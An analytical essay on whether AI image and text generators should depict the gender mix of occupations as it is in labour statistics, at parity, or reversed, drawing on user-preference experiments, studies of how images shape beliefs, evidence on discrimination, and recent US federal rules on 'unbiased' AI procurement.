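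National Review's *AI Is Sexist, UN Women Claims* makes a simple version of this case, arguing that an AI system generalised fairly when it wrote a story with a male doctor and a female nurse. UN Women had criticised the system for this. The article says that in the United States, female nurses outnumber male ones by about 9.5 to 1, and male doctors outnumber female ones by about 2 to 1.

That justifies one story, but not a model that writes the same story every time. If doctors and nurses are paired at random, those ratios give a male doctor and a female nurse in about 60 per cent of pairs (0.67 × 0.90). The figures that van der Linden and colleagues use, in which 46 per cent of doctors are women, lower this to 47 per cent. A set of stories that matched those figures would have some other combination more than half the time.

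It also isn't enough for a model to reflect its training data. Richter and colleagues borrow a distinction from Evans and others, who call a system truthful if its output matches facts about the world and honest if its output reflects what it learned from its data. A generator that draws only female nurses because it learned to expect them is honest in this sense but not truthful, since some nurses are men.

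The obvious objection is that a single picture or story isn't a claim about proportions. Someone who draws a male nurse hasn't claimed that most nurses are men, and male nurses do exist. Three American digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), make a more general version of this point. Accuracy is easy to define for a system that diagnoses diseases, because each case has a right answer. A chatbot can get individual facts wrong, but they think it makes no sense to describe its overall behaviour, or a search engine's algorithm, as accurate or inaccurate.

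A supporter can reply that people pick up patterns from many pictures, even if no single picture asserts anything. And for jobs, unlike most of what a chatbot writes about, there is an official figure to compare the pattern with. *INFELM* (2025), a method for testing image generators, turns the comparison into a pass mark. A generator passes for a group if

|n ÷ N − p| ≤ 0.2p,

where n is the number of pictures that show the group, N is the total number of pictures and p is the group's official share.

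A set of 100 pictures of nurses meets the target for women if at least 70 show women, so even an all-female set meets it. But to meet the target for men, between 11 and 15 pictures must show men. A generator that made each nurse a man with exactly the right probability, 12.7 per cent, would miss that range nearly half the time by chance. Checking whether a generator matches the statistics for a small minority therefore takes far more than 100 pictures.

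Older image generators were far from matching real statistics. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 per cent of the American workforce figures.

The reply works for someone who sees hundreds of generated pictures and has little other information about the job. It is much weaker for a user who wants one picture for a poster or a parent who asks for a bedtime story. The argument for matching the statistics is strongest when the user asks a factual question. If someone asks what share of nurses are men, "half" is false. But a model can answer that question correctly and still draw nurses in some other proportion, so the duty to tell the truth doesn't by itself determine what the pictures should show.

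### Legitimacy

The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on anyone being misled:

1. People disagree about what the ideal balance of women and men in a job would be, and about whether there is one.
2. A company with a very large public shouldn't impose its own answer to a question like that.
3. Anyone can check an official statistic, whatever their politics.
4. So developers should follow the statistics.

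*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) counters that any target is a value judgement, including one taken from official figures. The developer has to decide whether "cleaner" means janitors or housekeepers, and whether pictures should show today's workforce at all. The digital rights groups add that there is no unaltered model to go back to, because a model fresh from basic training is unsuitable for many tasks, and making it useful means choosing which answers to reward.

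Some choices do leave less room for the developer's opinions than others. Once a company names the country, year and job category, outsiders can check its figures, so it can't quietly adjust them. But parity is even easier to check, because it doesn't depend on any of those choices. Premise 3 therefore gives no reason to prefer the statistics to parity.

The argument favours the statistics only if we also assume that reproducing the present shares takes no side. People who think those shares come from free choices may accept this, but those who think they come partly from discrimination won't. The argument was supposed to avoid this kind of disagreement.

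A good objection to hidden ideals remains. *Who Defines Fairness?* proposes making the target an open setting, which the system records so that others can compare it with the pictures. If the target comes from statistics, a language model looks them up. Because it may get them wrong, the system also records the sources and the model's confidence, and uses a preset alternative when it finds no reliable figures. In tests on four older generators, including DALL·E 2, the method consistently brought the pictures closer to an even split. The tests show that a developer can declare a target and move towards it, but not which target to declare. Many users will never change the setting, so someone still has to choose the default.

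### What users say they want

The third argument starts from users:

1. Unless there is a good reason not to, a tool should give its users what they consider appropriate.
2. Users think that the proportions of women and men in pictures should fit reality.
3. So, unless there is a good reason not to, those proportions should fit reality.

Richter and colleagues give two reasons for taking users' views seriously. First, AI systems can influence people's moral judgements, so a system that departs from its users' standards may nudge users away from those standards without their noticing. Second, trying to educate users may provoke a backlash, which Richter and colleagues think happened with Gemini.

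Their experiment is the best evidence for premise 2. They recruited 719 Americans, representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant answered fifteen questions of the form "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?". Six were about the categories under study: chief executive, firefighter, nurse, "kindergartner" (evidently meaning a kindergarten teacher), thief and terrorist. The other nine, such as how many people suffer from depression, were included to disguise the study's purpose.

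Each participant then saw eleven AI-generated images for one randomly chosen category and picked the one they considered most appropriate. Each image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten. Half the participants saw the images in order of increasing numbers of women, and half saw them in the reverse order.

The table gives the average estimate of men's real share, followed by the percentage of participants who made each kind of choice. It leaves out those who thought the category was evenly split or got its majority gender wrong, about 6 per cent overall.

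| Category | Estimated share of men | Exactly their estimate | Even split | Mostly the under-represented gender | Same majority, but more balanced than their estimate | More lopsided than their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 80 | 18 | 5 | 16 | 43 | 12 |
| Firefighter | 82 | 32 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 37 |
| Nurse | 24 | 26 | 9 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 21 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 33 |
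| Terrorist | 85 | 24 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Thief | 73 | 26 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 31 |
| All six | – | 26 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 27 |

Twenty-six per cent chose exactly their own estimate of reality, 5 per cent chose parity, and 12 per cent chose a majority of the under-represented gender, as the compensatory target would require. Random clicking would have selected parity one time in eleven, or 9 per cent, so support for parity was very low. Another 14 per cent chose an image with only the dominant gender, although they knew that the category included both. Richter and colleagues suggest that these people wanted typical examples more than an accurate mix.

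Women answered much as men did. In every category, their average choice differed significantly from an even split, in the direction of what they believed the real share to be. The same was true of the half of the sample that scored lower on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes, so it isn't only sexist people who reject parity. That half averaged 16.2 on a scale from 8 to 56. The other half averaged 33.4, barely above the midpoint, so the study provides little evidence about people with strongly sexist views.

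### Support for some correction

The results varied by category. Both men and women wanted men's share of the chief executives to be about 14 percentage points lower than they believed it was, which would leave it at roughly two-thirds. For nurses, women wanted men's share to be 12 points higher than they believed it was, and men wanted it 9 points higher. Participants also chose a significantly more balanced share for terrorists than the one they estimated. For the other three categories, the average choice and the average estimate didn't differ significantly.

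Richter and colleagues think at least 26 per cent of people wanted to match reality. Of those who kept the right majority but missed their own estimate, two-thirds were off by only ten points, the smallest possible amount, and some had probably forgotten one of their fifteen answers.

But forgetting can't explain the results for chief executives. Faulty memory should produce errors in both directions, but 43 per cent chose a more balanced image that still had a male majority, and only 12 per cent chose a more lopsided one. In total, 64 per cent wanted more female chief executives than they thought there were, including those who chose an even split or a female majority. Half the participants who judged nurses wanted more male nurses than they thought there were. So most people rejected parity, but for chief executives most wanted some correction towards it.

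A regression that controlled for whether the category was mostly male and whether it was morally bad gave a similar result. A participant whose estimate of men's share was 10 points higher wanted only about 4.5 points more men in the picture, whereas exact matching would give 10. If participants forgot their answers, that would also lower this figure, but the result is consistent with people treating reality as a starting point that they were willing to adjust.

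The order of the tasks may also have encouraged matching. Participants always estimated how many people out of ten were men before they judged pictures of ten people. The nine unrelated questions were meant to weaken this effect, but some participants may still have treated the pictures as another counting question. The study also used only pictures of groups, so it didn't measure what people think of a single portrait, which can't show a proportion.

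### Belief and reality

The experiment compares the gender shares people want to see with the shares they believe are real, and those beliefs can be wrong. Participants estimated that 24 per cent of nurses were men, almost twice the real share of 12.7 per cent. On average, they preferred pictures in which about a third of the nurses were men. A generator that matched the labour statistics would therefore show far fewer male nurses than participants considered appropriate. They also estimated that 20 per cent of chief executives were women, which is too high for the 500 largest American companies but too low for chief executives in general.

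The arguments from truthfulness and expectations conflict when people's beliefs differ from the statistics. If people are wrong about the share of nurses who are women, the argument from truthfulness supports using the real share, because they could then learn from it, while the argument from expectations supports using the share they believe. A developer who relies on both arguments has to decide which matters more.

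Beliefs may also come partly from AI. If generators show few female engineers, and users take their idea of engineering from generated pictures, users will come to prefer pictures with few female engineers. Richter and colleagues list this feedback as a subject for future research. If the feedback is strong, users' preferences would be poor evidence for any target, since the generators would have helped to create them.

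Even a well-informed preference doesn't settle what is right. Richter and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that designers may put an ideal above users' preferences if they state their value judgements openly. They also think that people might change their minds after considering the principles behind the different targets. Their participants weren't asked to consider those principles.

### The US order against "woke AI"

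President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, turned parts of these arguments into purchasing rules. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers truthfully when users ask for factual information or analysis, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model doesn't manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

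The order's opening section counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, apparently a reference to Gemini.

The order binds agencies directly, and companies only through their contracts. A vendor that breaks the principles and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to anyone else.

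The Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their procedures by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. For image generators, agencies need to follow the guidance only "where practicable". The guidance drops the phrase "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle, and it expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

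Agencies have since written their own versions. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires vendors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, instead removed most mentions of the principles from its clause, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

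The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance treats the principles as mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the contract language. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice about an output that may break the rules.

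### Whether the order implies a statistical target

The order, Vought's guidance and the Energy Department's clause don't set a figure for how often a model should portray women in any job. The truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts, such as "What share of nurses are men?", and "Write a story about a nurse" isn't a request for facts.

The neutrality principle concerns a developer's reasons for changing an output, not how far the output is from the statistics. An image generator that shows only female nurses doesn't match the statistics, but it breaks neither principle if nobody intended that for ideological reasons. A hidden instruction to make half the engineers women probably would break the neutrality principle. The same instruction might be acceptable if users could easily find it, because the order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing the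 system prompt.

How the order would apply to a developer who told a generator to make 13 per cent of nurses men is less clear. That would match the labour statistics, but an official could still regard it as manipulating sexual representation. So the order discourages hidden corrections made for ideological reasons, but it may also discourage some that would bring outputs closer to the facts.

Critics of the rules object to this vagueness. The law firm Baker Botts warned that an earlier draft of the General Services Administration's clause gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from legitimate safety measures, so the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as forbidden ideology. The Energy Department now requires such tests. Brookings discusses the order under the heading "An invitation to discriminate?" and contrasts it with President Biden's order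 on AI, in which he warned that irresponsible use of AI had made existing inequities worse.

### From federal purchasing to private companies

A Federal Trade Commission proposal from July 2026 would extend the argument from expectations beyond government contracts. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* would apply the law against deceptive business practices to companies that market AI systems. The Commission argues that consumers reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy, so a company that distorts outputs for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving them. According to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*, the Commission has no test for telling deliberate steering from an honest mistake. When that article appeared, the public comment period had closed but the proposal wasn't final.

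Even this proposal would let companies choose a target other than the statistics. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the privacy lawyer Moriarty (2026) points out that the proposal's legal reasoning covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A developer could aim for parity if it said so clearly enough to change what consumers expect.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The paper is right about outputs that exaggerate real gender differences, because reducing the exaggeration makes them both more equal and more accurate.

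The digital rights groups accept that the purchasing order may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose what speech it adopts through its own purchases. They object to extending the idea beyond those purchases. A federal agency would cause outrage if it required newspapers to print a disclaimer whenever it thought they had put an ideal ahead of accuracy, and the groups see no difference when the publisher is an AI company. Their objection also applies to the argument from legitimacy. If people disagree too deeply about the right proportions for a company to decide, it is hard to see why a government agency should decide which corrections count as ideological.

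## The case for correcting toward equality

People who want models to correct real proportions towards equality argue that lopsided pictures and stories help keep jobs lopsided. They also argue that the current shares of men and women in jobs partly result from discrimination, which a model shouldn't copy. Experiments confirm that pictures can influence people, but the evidence is clearer against exaggerated pictures than against accurate ones. Discrimination has affected the shares in many jobs, but nobody knows what they would be without it, so developers can't get a target figure from this argument.

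### From pictures to jobs and back

One argument for correcting toward equality is that a model that matches the statistics also helps to keep them as they are. If an image generator shows only female nurses, a teenage boy who sees its pictures may be slightly less likely to consider nursing, and a hospital manager may be slightly less likely to imagine a man in the job. If fewer men then become nurses, that will show up in the next labour statistics and in the pictures used to train the next generator.

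In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, and later of 52. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries that the World Economic Forum rates as less gender-equal (correlations of 0.47 and 0.50). In Hungary and Turkey, about 90 per cent of the people shown were men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. These correlations don't show that inequality causes the skew. But because about half of all people are women, results that are 90 per cent men match neither real statistics nor an ideal of equality.

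To test the other half of the loop, they showed 130 Americans image results for four unfamiliar jobs: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The results for each job showed either 90 per cent men or equal numbers of women and men. Before seeing the images, participants mostly guessed that someone in these jobs would be a man. Afterwards, participants chose a woman as the more likely worker 58 per cent of the time when the images were balanced, and 31 per cent when they showed mostly men.

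Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant based only on their photographs. The published test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 64 per cent of the time after seeing gender-balanced pictures and 39 per cent after seeing mostly male ones. About two-thirds of that difference came from a change in which gender participants saw as typical of the job.

This is a large effect, and the best evidence that balanced pictures can change decisions. But Vlasceanu and Amodio deliberately chose jobs about which people had few prior beliefs, unlike nursing or engineering, so the pictures were almost the only information participants had. They also measured the effect immediately and didn't test whether it lasted.

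### Jobs that people already know

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked people what percentage of workers in familiar jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image results with altered proportions of women and repeated the question. The first estimates were fairly accurate and accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the official shares. For every ten percentage points of women added to the images, the second estimate rose by 0.7 points on average. Changing a set of nurse images from all women to half women would therefore lower the estimate by only about 3.5 points.

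Participants also had to pick one picture of each job for a business presentation, and they were more likely to choose one showing the gender that dominates the job. This preference could help keep such pictures in circulation, even if nobody intends it.

Images can also strengthen gender associations more than text does. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google for either images or written descriptions of 22 occupations, while a control group searched for unrelated things like apples. Participants then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches.

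The image group also associated men with science and women with the arts more strongly in a test of automatic associations, and still differed from the control group three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive. Their experiment had no balanced pictures, so it can't show whether parity would have helped. The findings may instead support leaving gender unstated, as many of the written descriptions did.

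Generated pictures can have a similar effect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Between two rounds, they saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of which showed white men. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. Summed across all three ethnic groups, men's share rose from 53.7 to 58.4 per cent, while it fell slightly in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

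According to the same paper, only 44.3 per cent of American financial managers are men. The generated pictures therefore moved people further from the facts. In another of the paper's experiments, people who worked with an accurate program became better at judging which way dots were moving. If the same is true of jobs, accurate pictures might improve people's beliefs.

Pictures can also mislead people even when they show the right shares of women and men. In their 2025 study of age, Guilbeault and colleagues had people search for pictures of occupations and upload one for each occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in the job to be 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man did. Showing equal numbers of women and men wouldn't correct that belief if the women in the pictures were still younger than the men.

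### Generated pictures and ideas about brilliance

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of balanced pictures from an image generator. Across three studies, 1,881 Americans believed they were testing a new image generator. Most saw four pictures for each of twelve occupations, six stereotypically male (such as physicist) and six stereotypically female (such as nurse). Some groups saw only pictures of objects, and one saw no pictures.

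Participants then took a test of how quickly they sorted words into categories. A positive score means that someone sorted faster when "men" and "brilliance" shared a key, which indicates an automatic association between the two. The table shows average scores.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
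| All four workers of the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of the four of the stereotypical gender | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four of the other gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't strengthen the association, and balanced pictures didn't weaken it. Pictures that reversed the stereotype lowered the score by 0.10 (0.29 standard deviations) in the first study. In the second, people who saw the reversed pictures scored significantly lower only than people who had seen no pictures. In the third, they scored slightly higher than people who saw objects. Compared with seeing objects, the average reduction across the three studies is about 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero with samples of this size.

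Participants' stated views on gender and brilliance didn't change in either study that measured them. Sim and colleagues retested some participants about ten weeks after the first study but don't list a lasting effect among their findings. They suggest that stereotyped pictures had no effect because the association was already strong and the exposure was brief. That may be right, but the study still provides no direct evidence that stereotyped pictures cause harm.

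One result suggests that balanced pictures influence what people want. In the third study, women who had seen balanced or reversed pictures were more likely to say that image generators should show women and men equally often. Men's preferences didn't change.

### How strong would the loop have to be?

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the influence. Let f be the percentage of men among new nurses that all other influences would produce, d the percentage of men in the pictures that people see, and k the weight of those pictures in people's choices. Then

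men among new nurses = (1 − k)f + kd.

Suppose f is 20 per cent and k is 0.07, the weight Kay and colleagues found for estimates made right after viewing. Men will then be 18.6 per cent of new nurses if the pictures show no men, and 22.1 per cent if half the nurses in the pictures are men. If k were 0.5, the figures would be 10 and 35 per cent, and the choice of target would matter a great deal.

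Now suppose the pictures always match the latest share of men, which starts at 12.7 per cent. With a k of 0.5, men will be 16.4 per cent of the next group of nurses, 18.2 per cent of the one after, and eventually 20 per cent. Pictures that keep up with the statistics slow the change but don't prevent it. If the pictures show no men, the share stays below 20 per cent permanently.

The real value of k is unknown because none of these experiments measured career choices. It could be higher than 0.07 because people see thousands of pictures, or lower because training as a nurse is a much bigger decision than answering a survey question. The argument from influence is therefore strong against generators that exaggerate real differences and much weaker against those that match them.

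### Copying an injustice

If discrimination helped produce today's gender shares, a model that copies them presents the result of a wrong as if it were simply a fact about women and men. This argument from injustice doesn't depend on how pictures influence people.

UC Davis' *Bias In, Bias Out* makes this argument from a feminist perspective. It reports that ChatGPT answered "Dad" when asked how the mayor's son should address the mayor. The article objects that this makes a woman in power an exception the user has to specify. It also blames the age of much of the text models learn from. Outdated text is a good reason to correct models towards today's statistics, but going beyond those statistics also requires arguing that today's shares of women and men in such roles are unjust.

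Some occupations have clearly had an unjust gender balance. Until 1982, a state university in Mississippi refused to admit men to its nursing school. The US Supreme Court ruled against it that year, partly because the policy reinforced the stereotype that nursing is women's work. In 1970, fewer than one in ten American doctors were women, compared with 46 per cent recently. A model that matched the 1970 statistics would have been a poor guide to how many women would become doctors once medical schools admitted them more freely.

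*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two worldviews that help explain the disagreement. It distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about, such as ability, from the data that are supposed to measure them. On the "what you see is what you get" view, the data show people roughly as they are. On the "we're all equal" view, groups don't differ in these qualities, so any difference between groups in the data is a distortion.

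They show that a procedure that is fair on one of these views can be unfair on the other. The data can't settle which view is right, because nobody can observe the underlying qualities directly. Their paper is about decisions such as university admissions, but the distinction also applies to pictures. If the share of men in nursing reflects what men and women want, pictures that match it don't reproduce an injustice. But the 12.7 per cent figure is distorted if men and women would be equally drawn to nursing in a fair society, and showing equal numbers of each corrects the distortion.

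These are extremes. Women and men could differ somewhat in what they want while discrimination makes the gap larger.

### What causes the gaps between jobs?

The most direct evidence about discrimination comes from experiments in which researchers send employers matched applications from fictional women and men. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 such experiments from 1976 to 2020. Employers used to favour men for mostly male jobs and gender-balanced ones, but after 2009 that preference had disappeared or slightly reversed. Discrimination against men who applied for mostly female jobs stayed about the same. So there is stronger evidence of current hiring discrimination against male nurses than against female engineers.

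But an average can hide differences between employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They found no significant overall gap between women and men, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. These experiments also measure only the employer's first response, so they can't detect unfair treatment at school, harassment at work or discrimination in promotion, any of which could affect who applies and who stays.

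Men and women differ widely in the work that interests them. In *Men and Things, Women and People* (2009), Su, Rounds and Armstrong combined results from questionnaires that asked about half a million people what work they would enjoy. On average, men were more interested in working with things and women in working with people, by 0.93 standard deviations. A randomly chosen man would score closer to the "things" end than a randomly chosen woman about three times in four.

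A difference of this size could give some jobs a very uneven gender balance without any discrimination in hiring. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a job attracts only people at least one standard deviation towards "things" from the midpoint between the two averages. Only about one in five of the people it attracts would be women.

But a questionnaire can't show where interests come from. Sim and colleagues cite research showing that children link brilliance with men by the age of six, long before they choose a career. There is also some evidence that biology influences interests. Girls with a medical condition that exposes them to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth tend to have more typically male interests. But the condition can also affect how they look and how others treat them, so this evidence doesn't completely isolate the effect of hormones.

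Researchers have also compared countries to test whether unequal treatment causes the gaps. If it does, the gaps should be smaller where women and men are more equal. *The Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education* (Stoet and Geary, 2018) reported that the gap in degrees in these subjects was larger in more equal countries. It suggested that women in richer and more equal countries are freer to follow their interests because they need a well-paid technical job less.

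The finding is disputed. Richardson, Reiches and colleagues (2020) couldn't reproduce the original figures with the method as first described, and Stoet and Geary published a correction. Richardson and colleagues also found that the result depended on how the study measured equality and women's share of degrees. Breda, Jouini and colleagues (2020), in *Gender stereotypes can explain the gender-equality paradox*, accept the pattern but explain it differently. They found that the belief that mathematics is for boys is stronger in richer and more equal countries. If they are right, the countries that score as most equal still have the influences that critics of the statistical target worry about.

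Neither worldview fits all of this evidence. Employers do discriminate in some jobs, and past exclusion was severe, so the present shares aren't simply what people want. But large differences in interests exist before anyone applies for a job, and nobody has shown that they would vanish in a fair society. The injustice argument is a good reason to deny labour statistics any special moral authority, but it isn't enough to establish parity as the alternative.

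### Which figure would be fair for nurses?

A developer who wants to raise the share of men among the nurses a model depicts has to decide how far to raise it. The obvious target is 50 per cent, but equality could also mean giving every job the same mix of men and women as the American workforce. About 53 per cent of nurses would then be men, because somewhat more men than women have jobs.

Another option is to use men's share of qualified applicants, which corrects only for discrimination by employers. Suppose employers hire a male applicant 80 per cent as often as an equally qualified woman. If they hired both equally often, the ratio of men to women would be 1.25 times as high, and men would make up 15.4 per cent of nurses instead of 12.7. If half of all applicants were men, employers would have to hire men only about one-seventh as often as women to produce the present share. The experiments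 show far less discrimination than that, so most of the gap must arise before anyone applies or after people are hired.

Applicants' choices may reflect past unfairness. A boy whose teachers laughed at the idea of nursing may never apply. A full correction would therefore use the share of nurses who would be men if nobody had faced discrimination or pressure. Nobody can observe that share, which could be 20 per cent, 40 per cent or something else.

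A better defence of parity doesn't require anyone to know this figure. Most users of an image generator see only a few pictures at a time. If each nurse has a 12.7 per cent chance of being a man, a set of four pictures will include no men 58 per cent of the time. With an even chance, that falls to 6 per cent. Someone who thinks users should usually see that men can be nurses therefore has a reason to show more male nurses than the statistics suggest.

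However, this defence supports showing some men, not necessarily half. A generator that included one man in every set of four would achieve the same aim.

### Whose ideal?

People with different views of gender roles would disagree about the ideal even if they agreed on all the facts.

People with a traditional view may think that women and men have different strengths and responsibilities, and that it is good for more women than men to work in caring jobs or look after children at home. They wouldn't see a mostly female nursing profession as a problem to correct. Some might think the current shares of women and men in paid work depart from the ideal because too many mothers have to take jobs.

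A liberal who cares most about free choice would accept any share of women in a job that results from fair opportunities, and so could not name the ideal figure in advance. If 80 per cent of nurses were still women after all the barriers had gone, that would be the liberal ideal, and a picture showing equal numbers of men and women would depart from it.

Feminists disagree about how much parity matters. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Susan Moller Okin hoped for a future in which women and men take part in every sphere of life in roughly equal numbers, from infant care to politics. That implies parity in nursing as much as in engineering. Other feminists care less about how many women are nurses than about how little society pays and respects people for work that women mostly do. They could reasonably object to a picture that makes nursing look more respectable by adding men.

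A developer who chooses parity is therefore adopting one of several ideals. This objection to parity isn't decisive, because matching the statistics isn't neutral either. But a phrase like "what the world should look like" leaves out that somebody had to choose whose ideal to use.

### Whether balanced pictures hide inequality

Some people who want more equality could object to balanced pictures. If an image generator shows as many female as male engineers, viewers may conclude that engineering no longer has a shortage of women and see less reason to support measures against it. A campaign about the shortage would need pictures that show it.

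One reply is that pictures barely affect people's estimates. By Kay and colleagues' figures, raising women's share of the pictures from 20 to 50 per cent would raise the average estimate by about 2 points. But a supporter of parity can't rely on this reply while also arguing that pictures strongly influence people. If the influence is weak, balanced pictures achieve little, and a stronger influence may do more good but also create more false beliefs.

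In the experiment on unfamiliar jobs, most of the benefit came through beliefs about which gender was typical. For a real job like engineering, the belief that about half the workers are women would be false, even if it led a manager to hire more fairly.

A better reply is to separate beliefs about how many women are engineers from beliefs about whether women can be good ones. Ideally, balanced pictures would change the second and leave the first accurate. Sim and colleagues found something like this in their first study, where reversed pictures weakened the link between men and brilliance without changing stated beliefs. But the result didn't hold up in the third study, and balanced pictures didn't produce it. Balanced pictures might still be able to do this, but nobody has shown it yet.

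### Favouring the under-represented gender

The compensatory target goes further than parity: a model would show mostly female engineers and mostly male nurses. Richter and colleagues mention two philosophers' defences of affirmative action that might support this target. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that preference in hiring can compensate for exclusion from workplaces, and Thomas Nagel argued that it can serve the common good without being unjust.

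Thomson's argument is hard to apply to pictures, because preferential hiring compensates a woman by giving her a job, while a generated picture of a female engineer compensates nobody. The argument also fits some jobs better than others. Men were excluded from nursing schools, but their disadvantage was smaller and much less general than women's. But the usual objection to affirmative action is weaker here, because no applicant loses a job when a generator draws a woman.

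Nagel's argument transfers better, but it depends on the pictures doing some good. Slightly more evidence supports reversed pictures than balanced ones as a way to weaken stereotypes. Only reversed pictures affected the link between men and brilliance, and pictures with 70 per cent women led Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants to see unfamiliar jobs as more typically female. However, the effect on brilliance was small and didn't reliably recur, and teaching people that an unfamiliar job is a women's job gives them a different stereotype.

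The compensatory target also misrepresents the workforce more than parity does, and its supporters would have to decide how far to exceed parity and when to stop. It has very little public support. When Sim and colleagues asked participants to choose a policy for generators, 44 per cent chose accurate proportions, 32 per cent equal numbers and only 4 per cent showing more women than men to reduce inequality. The target is easier to defend in a campaign that openly recruits female engineers, where viewers know why the pictures show mostly women, than in a general-purpose generator, which gives no such explanation.

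## Separating what a model knows from what it does

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues propose that a model should keep its information about women and men, and that developers should control when it acts on that information. The arguments for accuracy and for equality both seem to imply one standard for everything a model does, but separating information from action removes much of the conflict between these targets for factual questions and job applications. It helps much less when a user asks for a picture of a doctor without specifying gender.

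### Awareness instead of blindness

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe an AI system as perceiving the world and then acting on what it perceives. They call debiasing word vectors "fairness through blindness" because it changes the system's perception, and they argue that awareness is better.

The same word vectors could be used in a program that screens job applicants and in one that helps a historian study old job advertisements. Deleting the link between "nurse" and "she" from the vectors might make the screening program fairer but would ruin the historian's. Keeping the link in the vectors but out of the applicants' scores would let both work, because a program can ignore information in the vectors but can't restore information that someone has deleted.

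They also argue that what counts as prejudice changes over time and differs between cultures. For example, they found that word vectors reproduce the greater stigma attached to mental illness than to physical illness, and they ask who should decide whether to correct it. A rule about how one program acts is easier to revise than a set of vectors that many programs share.

The proposal draws on human behaviour. Someone may automatically associate men with careers and women with the home, but still learn that gender doesn't have to determine family roles, and act accordingly. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues want AI systems to have a similar explicit memory for rules. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan describes the aim as changing "how or whether" a system acts on its knowledge. The researchers had no algorithm for this in 2016 and called for long-term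 research. They also recommended choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible, which fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal because it changes what the system learns.

They write that "bias is meaning", so removing bias must damage meaning. The proposal doesn't need a claim this strong, because the historian needs the association whether or not it is part of a word's meaning. In a comment on Narayanan's post, Hal Daumé III objected that being male isn't part of what "doctor" means. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is the expectations people have about its use, but conceded that saying all bias is meaning may go too far.

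### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, distinguish descriptive accuracy (representing things as they are) from normative correctness (representing them as they ought to be). They imagine a camera called the iBlur that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would be useless for identifying a robber, because it would blur the robbery. A debiased model can similarly hide evidence of an injustice that someone wants to correct.

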